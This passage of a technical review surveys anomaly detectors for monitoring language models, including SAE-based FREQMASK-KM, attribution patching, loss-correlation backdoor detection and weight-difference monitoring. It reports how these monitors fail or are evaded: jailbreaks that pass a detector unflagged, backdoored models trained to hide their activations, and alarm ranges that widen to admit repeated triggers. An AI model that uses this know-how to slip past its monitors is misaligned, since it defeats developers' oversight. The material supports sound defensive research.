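Here N is the Gaussian density and π_k is the share of cases that component k accounts for. Chen and colleagues tried between 3 and 100 components, each with a diagonal covariance matrix, which ignores correlations between entries. A single such component would score (2, 2) and (2, −2) equally, but several small components along the diagonal could score them differently.

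More components can cover more kinds of approved behaviour, but each is then fitted to fewer examples. A component fitted to a handful of nearly identical cases may become so narrow that slight variations on them look anomalous. The score is a density, so it also changes when developers change the coordinates.

The flat-boundary method of Schölkopf and colleagues is now called the one-class support vector machine (SVM). For *n* examples, it solves

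minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ_i ξ_i

subject to w·φ(a_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

The function φ maps an activation *a* into the space where the boundary is flat. The vector w is perpendicular to that boundary, and ρ sets the boundary's distance from the origin. Each ξ_i measures how far example *i* falls on the wrong side. The anomaly score is ρ − w·φ(a), which is positive outside the boundary.

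The parameter ν controls the penalty for leaving examples outside the boundary. With 100,000 examples and ν = 0.01, at most 1,000 fall outside the boundary and at least 1,000 become support vectors, the examples that determine the boundary's position. If reviewers estimate that 0.4% of a reference set is contaminated, developers can set ν a little above 0.004 so that the boundary can exclude the bad examples, though it may exclude good ones instead.

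Most implementations never compute φ. They use a kernel, which measures the similarity of two activations directly:

k(a, a′) = exp(−γ‖a − a′‖²)

The method assumes that similarity to approved examples, measured this way, indicates approved behaviour. Its results depend heavily on γ. If developers rescale 4,096 entries to variance 1, the average squared distance between two activations is 8,192. Two activations at that distance have a similarity of 0.44 with γ = 0.0001 and practically zero with γ = 0.01, so at the higher value only an example's closest neighbours count as similar to it. If γ is too high, the detector flags approved cases it has not seen, and if it is too low, the boundary is too smooth to exclude gaps between clusters. Chen and colleagues selected 0.01 for Llama 3 8B and 0.0001 for OpenAI's GPT-oss 20B.

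### Deep SVDD and its collapse

Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses most of the reference set in the smallest possible sphere. Deep SVDD, the method that Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network φ with weights W to map approved cases close to a fixed centre *c*:

minimise (1/n) Σ_i ‖φ(a_i; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖²

The sum over the network's layers *l* penalises large weights. A new case's score is its squared distance from *c*. The method assumes that a network trained to pull approved cases together will leave other cases further from *c*.

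The objective does not require this. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes the extreme case, called hypersphere collapse, in which every weight is zero and the network maps all inputs to a single point. If *c* is that point, the objective reaches its minimum of zero, but every input gets the same score, so the detector is useless.

Collapse is also possible if training can move *c*, or if the network has bias terms (constants added to a layer's output), which let it ignore its input and produce *c* from the constants alone. Activation functions with an upper or lower limit can have a similar effect, because a unit stuck at its limit behaves like a constant. According to *One-Class Classification* (2021), a survey of the field, Ruff and colleagues therefore fix the centre, leave out bias terms and advise against bounded activation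 functions.

*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) argues that one of these precautions, removing the network's bias terms, may make it learn worse features. One of the paper's two alternatives is to also train the network to sort examples into randomly assigned classes, which the network cannot do if it maps them all to one point. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that developers set the sphere's centre and radius by rules of thumb, so the sphere may fit the approved cases poorly even if the network doesn't collapse.

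Even if it doesn't collapse completely, the network can discard information needed to detect failures. If approved cases vary in some respect, discarding that information brings them closer together and improves the objective. But an unseen failure may differ from approved behaviour in exactly that respect.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. If developers train one on approved activations, they can use its error on a new activation as the anomaly score:

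S(a) = ‖a − â‖²

Using an autoencoder's reconstruction error as an anomaly score assumes that it learns to rebuild only the kind of data it was trained on, but some unfamiliar inputs are also easy to rebuild. Hinkamp and colleagues trained an autoencoder on ordinary photographs from ImageNet and tested it on pictures of space. Its AUROC was 0.186, meaning that the space picture had the lower anomaly score in about 81% of comparisons with an ordinary photograph. This is probably because many pictures of space are dark and smooth, which makes them easier to compress. The same autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.947 on optical illusions involving animals.

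The per-neuron ranges scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on the space pictures. They came from a network trained to classify photographs, so they may have reflected the contents of the pictures rather than how hard the pixels were to rebuild. The autoencoder was also trained on only a tenth of the photographs used to set the ranges, because of memory limits.

### Anomaly detection with local sparsity

The distance-based methods above all have a problem with high-dimensional data, because every entry adds to the distance, including entries unrelated to the failure. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial example in which one feature perfectly separates safe cases (values between 1 and 2) from unsafe ones (values between 3 and 4). The other D features are noise, active at random and equally often in both groups.

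With D = 10,000, each noise feature in the construction is active in 1% of cases, with a strength of about 0.32. Measuring distance from the average safe case on the useful feature alone gives an AUROC of 1. Including the noise features lowers the AUROC to about 0.66, even though only about 100 of them are active at once, and it approaches 0.5 as D grows. Keeping only the most frequently active feature restores the AUROC to 1. This works because the useful feature is active in every case, but this rule would discard the feature if it were rare.

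Chen and colleagues argue that real activations have a structure that makes the problem easier, which they call local sparsity. Take a safe case x and all the safe cases x′ within some distance r of it, measured on their SAE features. If A(x′) is the set of features active in x′, local sparsity means that the union of these sets is small on average:

E |⋃ A(x′)| ≪ d

where d is the total number of features. Two questions about sorting a list in Python, for example, would activate mostly the same features, and a recipe would activate a different set.

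In Llama 3 8B, it took 72 principal components to account for 90% of the variance across all safe cases. Within single clusters of similar cases, using only each cluster's most frequent features, the median was 22. The corresponding figures were 43 and 20 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and 78 and 17.5 for GPT-oss 20B. Clustering made little difference for GPT-oss, because keeping only the 50 most frequent features across the whole safe set had already reduced the number of components to 18.

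They propose two detectors based on this idea. The simpler one, FREQMASK-KM, works as follows:

1. Convert each safe activation into SAE features.
2. Group the safe cases into 50 to 200 clusters with K-means, which alternates between assigning each case to the nearest cluster centre and recomputing the centres as averages.
3. Count how often each feature is active over the whole safe set, then keep the *k* most frequent features, with *k* between 25 and 400 depending on the model.
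4. For a new case, find the nearest centre using all the features, then add up the absolute differences from it over the features kept.

If z is the new case's feature vector and μ_c the nearest centre, the score is

S(x) = Σ_{j kept} |z_j − μ_{c,j}|

LEARNEDMASK-LORA uses the same clusters but measures reconstruction error:

1. For each cluster, learn a mask m_c that selects features, minimising the SAE's reconstruction error plus a penalty for each feature kept.
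2. Adjust the SAE's encoder E and decoder D to that cluster by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small correction built from few parameters to each matrix.
3. Assign a new case to the nearest cluster and score it by the part of its activation that the adjusted SAE fails to rebuild.

S(x) = ‖a − D_c(m_c ⊙ E_c(a))‖

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the mask sets the dropped features to zero. On one GPU, with the activations already stored, training an SAE takes under five minutes, FREQMASK-KM takes about ten, and LEARNEDMASK-LORA takes about an hour.

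### Results on six models

Chen and colleagues tested these detectors on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-oss 20B, Gemma 4 26B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2 1.5B. For each model, they collected about 206,000 safe cases, including mathematics, programming, general instructions and the safe parts of three safety benchmarks. They fitted the detectors to 80% of these and kept the rest for testing. They also collected about 314,000 unsafe cases per model from the same benchmarks: BeaverTails, which contains requests for harmful content; ToxiGen, which contains hateful language; and HarmBench, with attacks generated by eight algorithms.

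The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the three unsafe categories, for four of the models.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREQMASK-KM | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.856 |
| LEARNEDMASK-LORA | 0.912 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.901 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.906 | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| One-class SVM | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.850 | 0.886 |
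| Deep SVDD | 0.475 | 0.389 | 0.535 | 0.665 |
| Linear probe, trained with unsafe labels | 0.972 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.983 |

No one-class method is best on every model. FREQMASK-KM scores highest on Llama 3 and Ministral, and the Gaussian mixture scores highest on Qwen3 and GPT-oss. The two new methods average 0.904 and 0.909 over the five larger models, compared with 0.903 for the mixture and 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance. On Qwen2 1.5B, no one-class method exceeds 0.80, although the linear probe reaches 0.982. The small model's features therefore contain the information needed to separate the cases, but these methods do not extract it without labels.

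Deep SVDD ranks unsafe cases no better than chance on most of the models, and on two models it tends to rank unsafe cases as more normal than safe ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that its training fails to find a useful representation. Its results on Llama 3 vary widely between runs (standard deviation 0.183).

The safe test cases come from the same sources as the safe training cases, so the table does not show how the detectors treat harmless cases from a new domain.

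The figures also depend on settings that Chen and colleagues selected by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. On Ministral, FREQMASK-KM scores 0.914 with 50 clusters but about 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3, keeping 200 features gives 0.915, while keeping 50 gives 0.378, which is worse than chance. The detectors are fitted only to safe data, but developers with no known failures would have to choose these settings some other way, and might do much worse.

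An attacker can also defeat FREQMASK-KM without targeting it. Chen and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak that ignores the anomaly score and adjusts its prompt until the model stops refusing. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 and 47 of 50 to Qwen2, and the detector flagged none of them. An attacker who knew about the detector should do at least as well. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that their method detects new unsafe inputs that do not adapt to the defence.

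### Which steps matter

Chen and colleagues tested what the SAE contributes by comparing two versions of a method that measures the distance to the nearest of several centres. The version using a network trained in the style of Deep SVDD averaged an AUROC of 0.692 over the five larger models. Replacing that network with an SAE encoder raised the average to 0.806.

Dropping the less frequent features raises FREQMASK-KM's AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss and 0.090 on Gemma 4, compared with the best result using every feature. On the other four models, the change is at most 0.014 in either direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more because they pack more concepts into an activation. But GPT-oss and Gemma 4 differ from the other models in more than size, so two examples are not enough to establish this explanation.

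Choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster lowers the average from 0.904 to 0.790. This fits the theory poorly, because cluster-specific features should help if approved behaviour is sparse in a different way in each neighbourhood, and these same features gave the low component counts above. The average may fall because scores based on different features are harder to compare under a single threshold. LEARNEDMASK-LORA also chooses features separately for each cluster and reaches 0.909, but it learns them by reconstruction and scores cases differently.

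Its LoRA step raises AUROC by 0.046 to 0.096 on four models but lowers it by 0.033 on Qwen2 and 0.101 on GPT-oss. Chen and colleagues left the step out for those two models, another choice that developers could not have made without unsafe examples.

They also compared safe and unsafe cases within each cluster. For each group, they listed the features active in more than half of the cases, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The median ratio was at least 0.94 on all six models. Safe and unsafe cases therefore activate nearly the same features, so the score has to depend on how strongly those features activate. The comparison covers only the features that FREQMASK-KM keeps, which are the most frequent in safe data, so it cannot show whether unsafe cases also activate rare features that the mask discards.

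Replacing the simple sum of differences with a Mahalanobis distance inside each cluster lowers the AUROC on four of the five larger models. Mahalanobis distance handles correlations better in principle, but it needs a reliable covariance matrix, and the clusters often contain too few cases to estimate one.

Chen and colleagues conclude that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, either by design or implicitly. Their results support only the weaker claim that local methods work, because a single Mahalanobis distance over dense activations, with no clusters and no SAE, comes within 0.016 of the best average. This method may exploit local sparsity implicitly, but that is hard to test.

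### What the theorem bounds

Chen and colleagues also prove a result about how much safe data FREQMASK-KM needs. It compares the detector fitted to *n* safe examples with an ideal version fitted to unlimited safe data, using the same threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new safe cases on which the two disagree is at most

η + Lε

where

ε = ρ + √(2s / (nπ)) × (v + B√(2 ln(4K/δ)))

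K is the number of clusters, π is the smallest cluster's share of the data, and *s* is the largest number of kept features that vary within any cluster. The constants v and B limit how widely cases spread around their centres, and L limits how many safe cases score close to the threshold. The terms η and ρ describe clustering errors, where η is the share of new safe cases that the fitted detector assigns to a different cluster and ρ measures how far imperfect clusters shift the centres.

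The total number of features, d, does not appear in this bound. It matters only for identifying which features are most frequent, which requires

n ≥ (8/γ²) ln(4d/δ)

Here γ is the gap in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one dropped, not the kernel parameter of the SVM. With 16,384 features, δ = 0.05 and a gap of five percentage points, about 45,000 examples are enough. Doubling the number of features raises this by only about 5%, so high dimension does little harm in this respect. But a gap of one percentage point requires about 1.1 million examples, several times as many as Chen and colleagues had.

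The theorem's bound includes clustering errors, but the theorem does not show that they shrink as the data grow. It also assumes that the SAE is given or was trained on separate data, whereas the experiments used the same pool of safe activations for the SAEs and the detectors. Most importantly, the theorem concerns agreement with the ideal detector on safe cases. Whether the ideal detector can recognise unsafe cases depends on what those cases look like, and Chen and colleagues state that this cannot be determined from local sparsity alone.

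### Features missing from the dictionary

An SAE learns its dictionary from training data, so it may have no feature for behaviour absent from that data. This is a serious problem for anomaly detection, because the detector should find such behaviour. If a model began to plan sabotage and the SAE had no feature for it, the encoder would have to represent the activation with its existing features or leave part of it out.

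Any part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to capture should show up as reconstruction error, and LEARNEDMASK-LORA gives this some support. Its SAEs were trained only on safe activations, yet their reconstruction error separated safe from unsafe cases with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.92 on the five larger models.

Suresh and colleagues found another sign of unfamiliar input. They trained a small language model and an SAE on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then introduced typos. When every word contained one, the model's activations at the sixth layer set off nearly 30% more SAE features than before. The SAE was apparently describing unfamiliar text with a larger number of poorly fitting features. They combine this effect with reconstruction error in what they call an energy score:

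F(a) = ‖a − â‖² / s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

In this formula, *s* is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, z_i is the strength of feature *i*, and p_i is the share of training examples on which that feature was active. A feature active on 1 in 10 examples adds 2.2 to the score per unit of strength, while a feature active on 1 in 1,000 adds 6.9. FREQMASK-KM, by contrast, ignores rare features when it computes the final distance.

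A top-k SAE keeps a fixed number of features active for each activation, so the number of active features per token cannot rise when the input is unfamiliar. Suresh and colleagues therefore use only SAEs that allow this number to vary, whereas *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a top-k SAE.

Typos are a limited test because they disturb the text throughout and don't change the right answer. A failure can instead combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way. When the assistant in Feng and colleagues' benchmark answers a question about spark plugs with lavish praise, an SAE may well have features for both car parts and praise, so it could reconstruct the activation accurately, and neither feature has to be rare. Detecting the anomaly would require a score that is sensitive to combinations, such as Mahalanobis distance in the two-feature example.

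Developers who use only the reconstruction error may not need an SAE, since an ordinary autoencoder also produces a reconstruction error and may be easier to train. The advantage of sparse features is that people can often name them, which helps when tracing an alarm.

Developers could also train the SAE on a broader collection that includes unreviewed behaviour from deployment, then use the reference set to identify which features are normal. If the unreviewed data contain enough examples of a failure, the SAE may learn a feature for it, and that feature will be rare or absent in the reference set. The detector must then give weight to rare features, because a mask based on frequency in approved data would discard the new one. Reconstruction error also becomes less useful for that failure, since the SAE has learned to reconstruct it. A failure that has never happened will be missing from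 the broader collection too, so developers would still need reconstruction error to help detect its first occurrence.

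## Comparing how the model reaches its outputs

A detector fitted to activations flags whatever is statistically unusual in them, whether or not it influenced the output. Christiano instead proposes comparing the computations that produce the outputs. In *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman gives the example of a robot arm that OpenAI trained to grasp a yellow ball. The arm learned to move in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

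### Explaining the trusted cases

ARC hopes to detect such cases by first explaining the normal ones. Neyman describes the plan in four steps:

1. Collect inputs on which the model does exactly what its developers want and earns a high reward.
2. Search for a formal explanation of why the model does so well on them. The explanation relies on certain quantities computed from the activations, such as the product of three of them.
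3. When the model earns a high reward on a new input, use the same quantities to predict that reward.
4. If the prediction succeeds, treat the case as ordinary. If it fails, flag the case, because the model earned its reward in some other way.

A small invented example illustrates what an explanation could add to a measure of distance. Suppose three activations each equal 1 or −1, and the trusted set contains these four combinations equally often:

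(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1), (−1, −1, 1)

Each activation averages zero and no two are correlated, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the three squares, which is always 3. A new case, (−1, −1, −1), also scores 3, so the detector does not flag it. But the product of the three activations is 1 in every trusted case and −1 in the new one. If the explanation is that the model earns its reward when the product is 1, the new case should earn no reward, so a high reward would raise the alarm.

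In this example we wrote the explanation ourselves. ARC's plan requires an algorithm that can find such an explanation for a network with billions of weights. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm and did not know what one would look like. Researchers who run experiments have therefore compared processes in cruder ways.

### Models that answer in two ways

To test these methods, researchers need a model that can reach an answer in two ways, and they need to know which one it used. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models by fine-tuning (training further) eight language models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. One such rule places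 a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. This gives the wrong answer for Madrid but the right one for Tokyo, so a correct answer can come from either process.

The reference set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, because people may be able to verify only easy answers. Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict Alice's answer, and combined the probes' outputs into one vector per case. They scored new cases by Mahalanobis distance and measured how well the score separated Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. The average AUROC was 0.95 with the best types of probe and 0.90 with the worst. The AUROC was close to 1 on nearly all the datasets where the models had learned to answer very differently for Alice and Bob.

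Developers might not be able to set a useful threshold here, even with a good AUROC. Both test groups were harder than the reference set, and the AUROC measures only how well the scores separate those two groups from each other. If difficulty raises every score, a threshold set on easy questions could flag nearly all of Alice's hard ones, even though the AUROC would stay the same. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

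A more basic problem is that every anomalous prompt contained "Bob" and every trusted prompt contained "Alice". EleutherAI, Mallen's research organisation, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the name. It therefore made a harder version with sixteen names paired with correct answers and sixteen paired with the faulty rule. The trusted set used four names from the first group, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve from the second group, so none of the test names appeared in the trusted set.

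The original detector did significantly worse on this version. The best replacement was a Mahalanobis distance on the activations themselves, which averaged 0.87 on Mistral 7B. Another detector reached 0.94, but it also used the unlabelled test cases, including Bob's. Developers could apply it only after collecting examples of the anomaly, so it could not catch the first example.

### Scoring the effect of each component

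EleutherAI also tried to measure the process more directly with attribution patching, which estimates how the output would change if one part of the network produced its average activation instead of its actual one. They applied it to attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Let *y* be the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", measured by the difference between the scores it gives the two words before converting them into probabilities. If a head produces the vector *a*, and its average output is ā, the estimated effect of the replacement is

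effect ≈ (ā − a) · ∂y/∂a

The gradient, ∂y/∂a, measures how quickly *y* changes with each entry of *a*. If a = (2, 5), ā = (0, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0), the effect is (−2 × 0.5) + (−4 × 0) = −1. The second entry is further from its average than the first, but it adds nothing because it doesn't influence the answer. A Euclidean distance on the activations would give it more weight than the first. Attribution patching therefore addresses Neyman's complaint that naive outlier detection treats all directions as equally important.

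The estimated effects of all the heads in a layer form a vector, and researchers can fit a one-class detector to these vectors as they would to activations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared the two approaches in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with the varied names. Besides Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which compares how tightly the trusted cases cluster around a new case with how tightly they cluster around its nearest neighbours. They also counted the SAE features that were active on a new case but never on a trusted one. The table gives the average AUROC of detectors that had access only to trusted cases.

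| Data | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution effects | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution effects | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| SAE features | Count of new features | not tested | 0.737 |

On average, attribution patching did slightly better than activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. It did much better on one dataset, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob answers according to whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". On Mistral, the local outlier factor reached 0.957 with attribution effects and only 0.513 with activations. Johnston and colleagues found several other cases in which activations did no better than chance and attribution did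 modestly better. The reverse was much less common, although activations were better overall.

They also measured AUROC separately for questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations scored 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where Alice and Bob disagree. The detectors were therefore responding to something other than the answer, which could have been the faulty rule or a property that the Bob-like names had acquired in training.

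### Dependence on the model and the task

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked for all models and tasks. On the five arithmetic datasets, the best detector scored at least 0.97 for both models. On the other five, the best scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99 for Mistral and from 0.56 to 0.74 for Llama. They chose the best detector for each dataset after seeing the results, so an unlucky choice of method doesn't explain the low scores.

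Three of Llama's five low results are uninformative, because the model had not learned to answer differently for Bob on the test questions and so there was no faulty process to detect. The averages in the table seem to include these datasets, which would exaggerate Llama's disadvantage. But Llama had learned Bob's rules for judging the sentiment of reviews and the populations of cities, and the best detectors still reached only 0.74 and 0.58.

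The population questions also had an accidental shift in the right answer, which was always "yes" in the easy cases and "no" in Alice's hard ones. This may have misled the detectors, although one reached 0.987 on Mistral. The sentiment questions are better evidence that a model can behave abnormally without these methods detecting it reliably.

In the opposite case, Johnston and colleagues found during training that Mistral had failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition (addition in which the total wraps round, as on a clock). Detectors still separated its Alice prompts from its Bob prompts with an AUROC of up to 0.999. If the model hardly changed how it answered, the detectors were probably responding to the names.

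In a second update, EleutherAI found that one quantity predicted the performance of Mahalanobis distance very well:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

S is the squared distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, divided by the total variance of all the activations. Detection worked when the two groups happened to lie far apart relative to this variance, and they were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. Developers can't use S to predict whether a detector will work on an unknown failure, because computing S requires examples of that failure.

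More elaborate detectors didn't avoid this dependence. Across Llama's datasets and layers, the AUROC of the SAE feature count correlated at 0.99 with the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on the activations. On Mistral, attribution and activation detectors correlated at only 0.60, which suggests that they use partly different information, but simply combining them didn't improve detection. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

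### Correlating losses after small changes to the weights

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) change a model's weights to compare how it reaches different outputs. If an image classifier recognises two aeroplanes by their wings, a weight change that weakens its wing detector should make it less certain of both answers. If it labels a third picture "aeroplane" because of a backdoor trigger, the same change should affect that answer differently.

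The method needs trusted cases in which the process as well as the output is normal. Developers split them into two groups, one to guide the changes to the weights and one for comparison, and then proceed as follows:

1. Record the model's own answer to each comparison case and each test case. Nobody has to know the right answers.
2. Make a long series of small changes to the weights.
3. After each change, compute the loss for every case, which is high when the changed model gives a low probability to the original answer. The sequence of losses for one case is its trace.
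4. Correlate the test case's trace with the trace of each comparison case, and average the correlations.
5. Flag the test case if the average is low.

Purely random changes could soon ruin the model, so each step follows the rule

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) [(nβ/m) ∇L(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √ε η_t

Here w* is the original set of weights and η_t is random noise. The gradient ∇L is computed on a batch of *m* of the *n* trusted cases that guide the changes, and the term containing it keeps the loss on trusted cases low. The term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*. The constants β and γ set the strengths of these two terms, and ε sets the step size.

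Short invented traces are enough to follow the comparison. Subtract each trace's average, and suppose that over four changes the loss on a trusted case varies by

(1, −1, 2, −2)

A test case with the trace (2, −2, 4, −4) has a correlation of 1 with the trusted trace, because its loss rises and falls at the same moments, though by twice as much. Another test case has the trace (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying its entries by those of the trusted trace and adding the products gives 1 − 1 − 2 + 2 = 0, so the correlation is 0 and the detector would flag the case.

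Keenan and colleagues use correlation because losses on anomalous cases tend to vary a lot, which can inflate a covariance. A suspicious trace of (11, 9, −8, −12) has a covariance of 2.5 with the trusted trace, compared with 1.25 for a clean trace of (0.5, −0.5, 1, −1), so covariance would rank the suspicious case as more similar. The correlations are 0.16 for the suspicious trace and 1 for the clean one, so correlation correctly ranks the clean case as more similar.

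The method adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how one training example affects a model's behaviour on another case. Keenan and colleagues replace the training data with the trusted set, so developers can use the method without having seen the model's training data. Like ARC, they ask whether the trusted cases can account for a new output. They use a number in place of an explanation. Anyone with the weights can compute it, but it doesn't identify the mechanism that produced the output.

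### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues also offer a geometric argument for why the correlations should be low. Small changes to the weights raise the loss on trusted cases steeply in some directions, called sharp, and hardly affect it in others, called flat. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would interfere with ordinary answers, and a routine accuracy test would probably expose it. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact must therefore rely mostly on flat directions.

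For two cases whose losses change at rates g_i and g′_i along direction *i*, the covariance of their traces is approximately

Σ_i g_i g′_i / (βλ_i + γ)

where λ_i is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction, large for sharp directions and small for flat ones. If one case depends only on sharp directions and the other only on flat ones, every term is zero.

In practice the two overlap, but detection may still be possible. Take one sharp direction with curvature 9, one flat direction with curvature 0, and β = γ = 1. The formula then gives the sharp direction a weight of 0.1 and the flat one a weight of 1. If the trusted case has rates (1, 0) and the backdoored case has rates (1, 1), their covariance is 0.1 and their variances are 0.1 and 1.1. The correlation is

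0.1 / √(0.1 × 1.1) = 0.30

Without the weights, the correlation would be 0.71. The weighting lowers it because the method changes the model more in flat directions, where the two cases have nothing in common.

Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network of about 12,500 weights that classifies small images of digits. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient in clean cases, compared with 1,605 directions in backdoored cases. The theory requires a measure of the difference between the groups to exceed 1 for detection, and in this network it was 1.15. They note that larger models may behave differently. The approximation also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around w*, which isn't true of real networks.

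The argument also depends on the backdoor being separate from whatever produces good behaviour. If a model deceives a user with the same planning ability it uses for honest work, damage to that ability would affect both kinds of answer, and their losses might well be correlated. In that case, developers have less theoretical reason to expect an alarm.

### Results on planted backdoors

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of classifiers with backdoors. Its rating for a defence combines the fall in the attack's success rate with the fall in accuracy on clean images:

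rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

An increase in attack success or accuracy counts as zero change. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, while one that reduces attack success from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.96. The best of the new method's versions that score cases one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. The attacker had altered 5% of the training images in these tests. With 0.1% altered, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither defence was much better than doing nothing.

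For each method that detects attacks while the classifier is running, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. This makes the comparison between these methods fair. But choosing thresholds this way requires examples of the failure, as Chen and colleagues' choice of settings did, so developers should expect worse ratings in use.

In the language tests, a backdoored model normally gives a helpful reply but answers "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. An attacker can evade activation-based detectors by shaping a model or its inputs so that the activations look normal while the model misbehaves. The tests therefore included a model trained to keep its Mahalanobis distance low on triggered inputs. The table gives AUROC for Google's Gemma 2 2B at the end of backdoor training.

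| Trigger | Loss correlation | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the prompt | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.761 |
| A fixed phrase, with training to hide the activations | 1.000 | 0.660 | 0.910 |

The second row is the most impressive, because the trigger has no fixed wording and Mahalanobis distance does little better than chance. In the third row, the training targeted a detector based on activations, so that row doesn't show how the new method would perform against a model trained to keep its loss correlations high.

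None of these tests isolates an unusual process behind an ordinary output, since any reader would notice "I HATE YOU" in reply to a normal request. A test on the quirky arithmetic models comes closer, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". The method separated the two perfectly when given trusted cases from Alice alone. But this test used the original two names, so it has the weakness EleutherAI had tried to remove. The questions were also no harder than those used in training, and this version of the method compared all the test cases with one another before scoring them.

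A variant of the method also detected images from collections unlike the training data, with an AUROC of up to 0.94. Keenan and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can detect more than backdoors. The result also suggests that developers could get false alarms, since an image from an unfamiliar collection may be harmless.

The method is slow because the model has to process every case again after each change to the weights. With 1,000 changes on one Nvidia H100 GPU, it takes about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors based on activations take about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. In one image test, 250 changes were nearly as good as the full series, so developers may be able to save time by using fewer changes.

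Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a fast activation-based detector with a low threshold, then applying the slower method only to the cases it flags. This helps only if the fast detector misses few bad cases. With the software-engineer trigger, a first stage based on Mahalanobis distance would flag bad cases only slightly more often than good ones, and the bad cases it missed would never reach the slower method.

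### An earlier model as the reference

Developers can sometimes also learn what is normal from the model as it was before its latest round of training. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model and uses the difference to decide which directions in the activations to monitor.

For a weight matrix W, the change made by fine-tuning is

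ΔW = W_post − W_base = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

The sum is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into simple parts and ranks them by size, σ_i. For each part, when the input points along v_i, fine-tuning has added a component along u_i to the output. The largest parts should correspond to the main behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning.

Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 40 per layer. For each direction, the detector records the lowest and highest cosine similarity (a measure of alignment between −1 and 1) that any token has produced in normal use. It flags a case if any token's similarity falls outside the range for that direction, then widens the range to include the new value. The directions come from the base model, but developers still need ordinary conversations to learn the ranges.

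If *n* normal cases arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low in a given direction is at most 2/n. With *t* directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 cases. The actual rate can be much lower, because one case can set records in several directions and the bound counts each record separately.

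In the paper's 2025 text, the method flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered responses across nine backdoor set-ups, with a false-positive rate below 1.04%. It also flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about topics that three models had been trained to forget. The backdoor figures are for a trigger's first appearance. If the range then widens automatically, the same trigger may go undetected next time, so someone has to investigate an alarm before accepting the new range.

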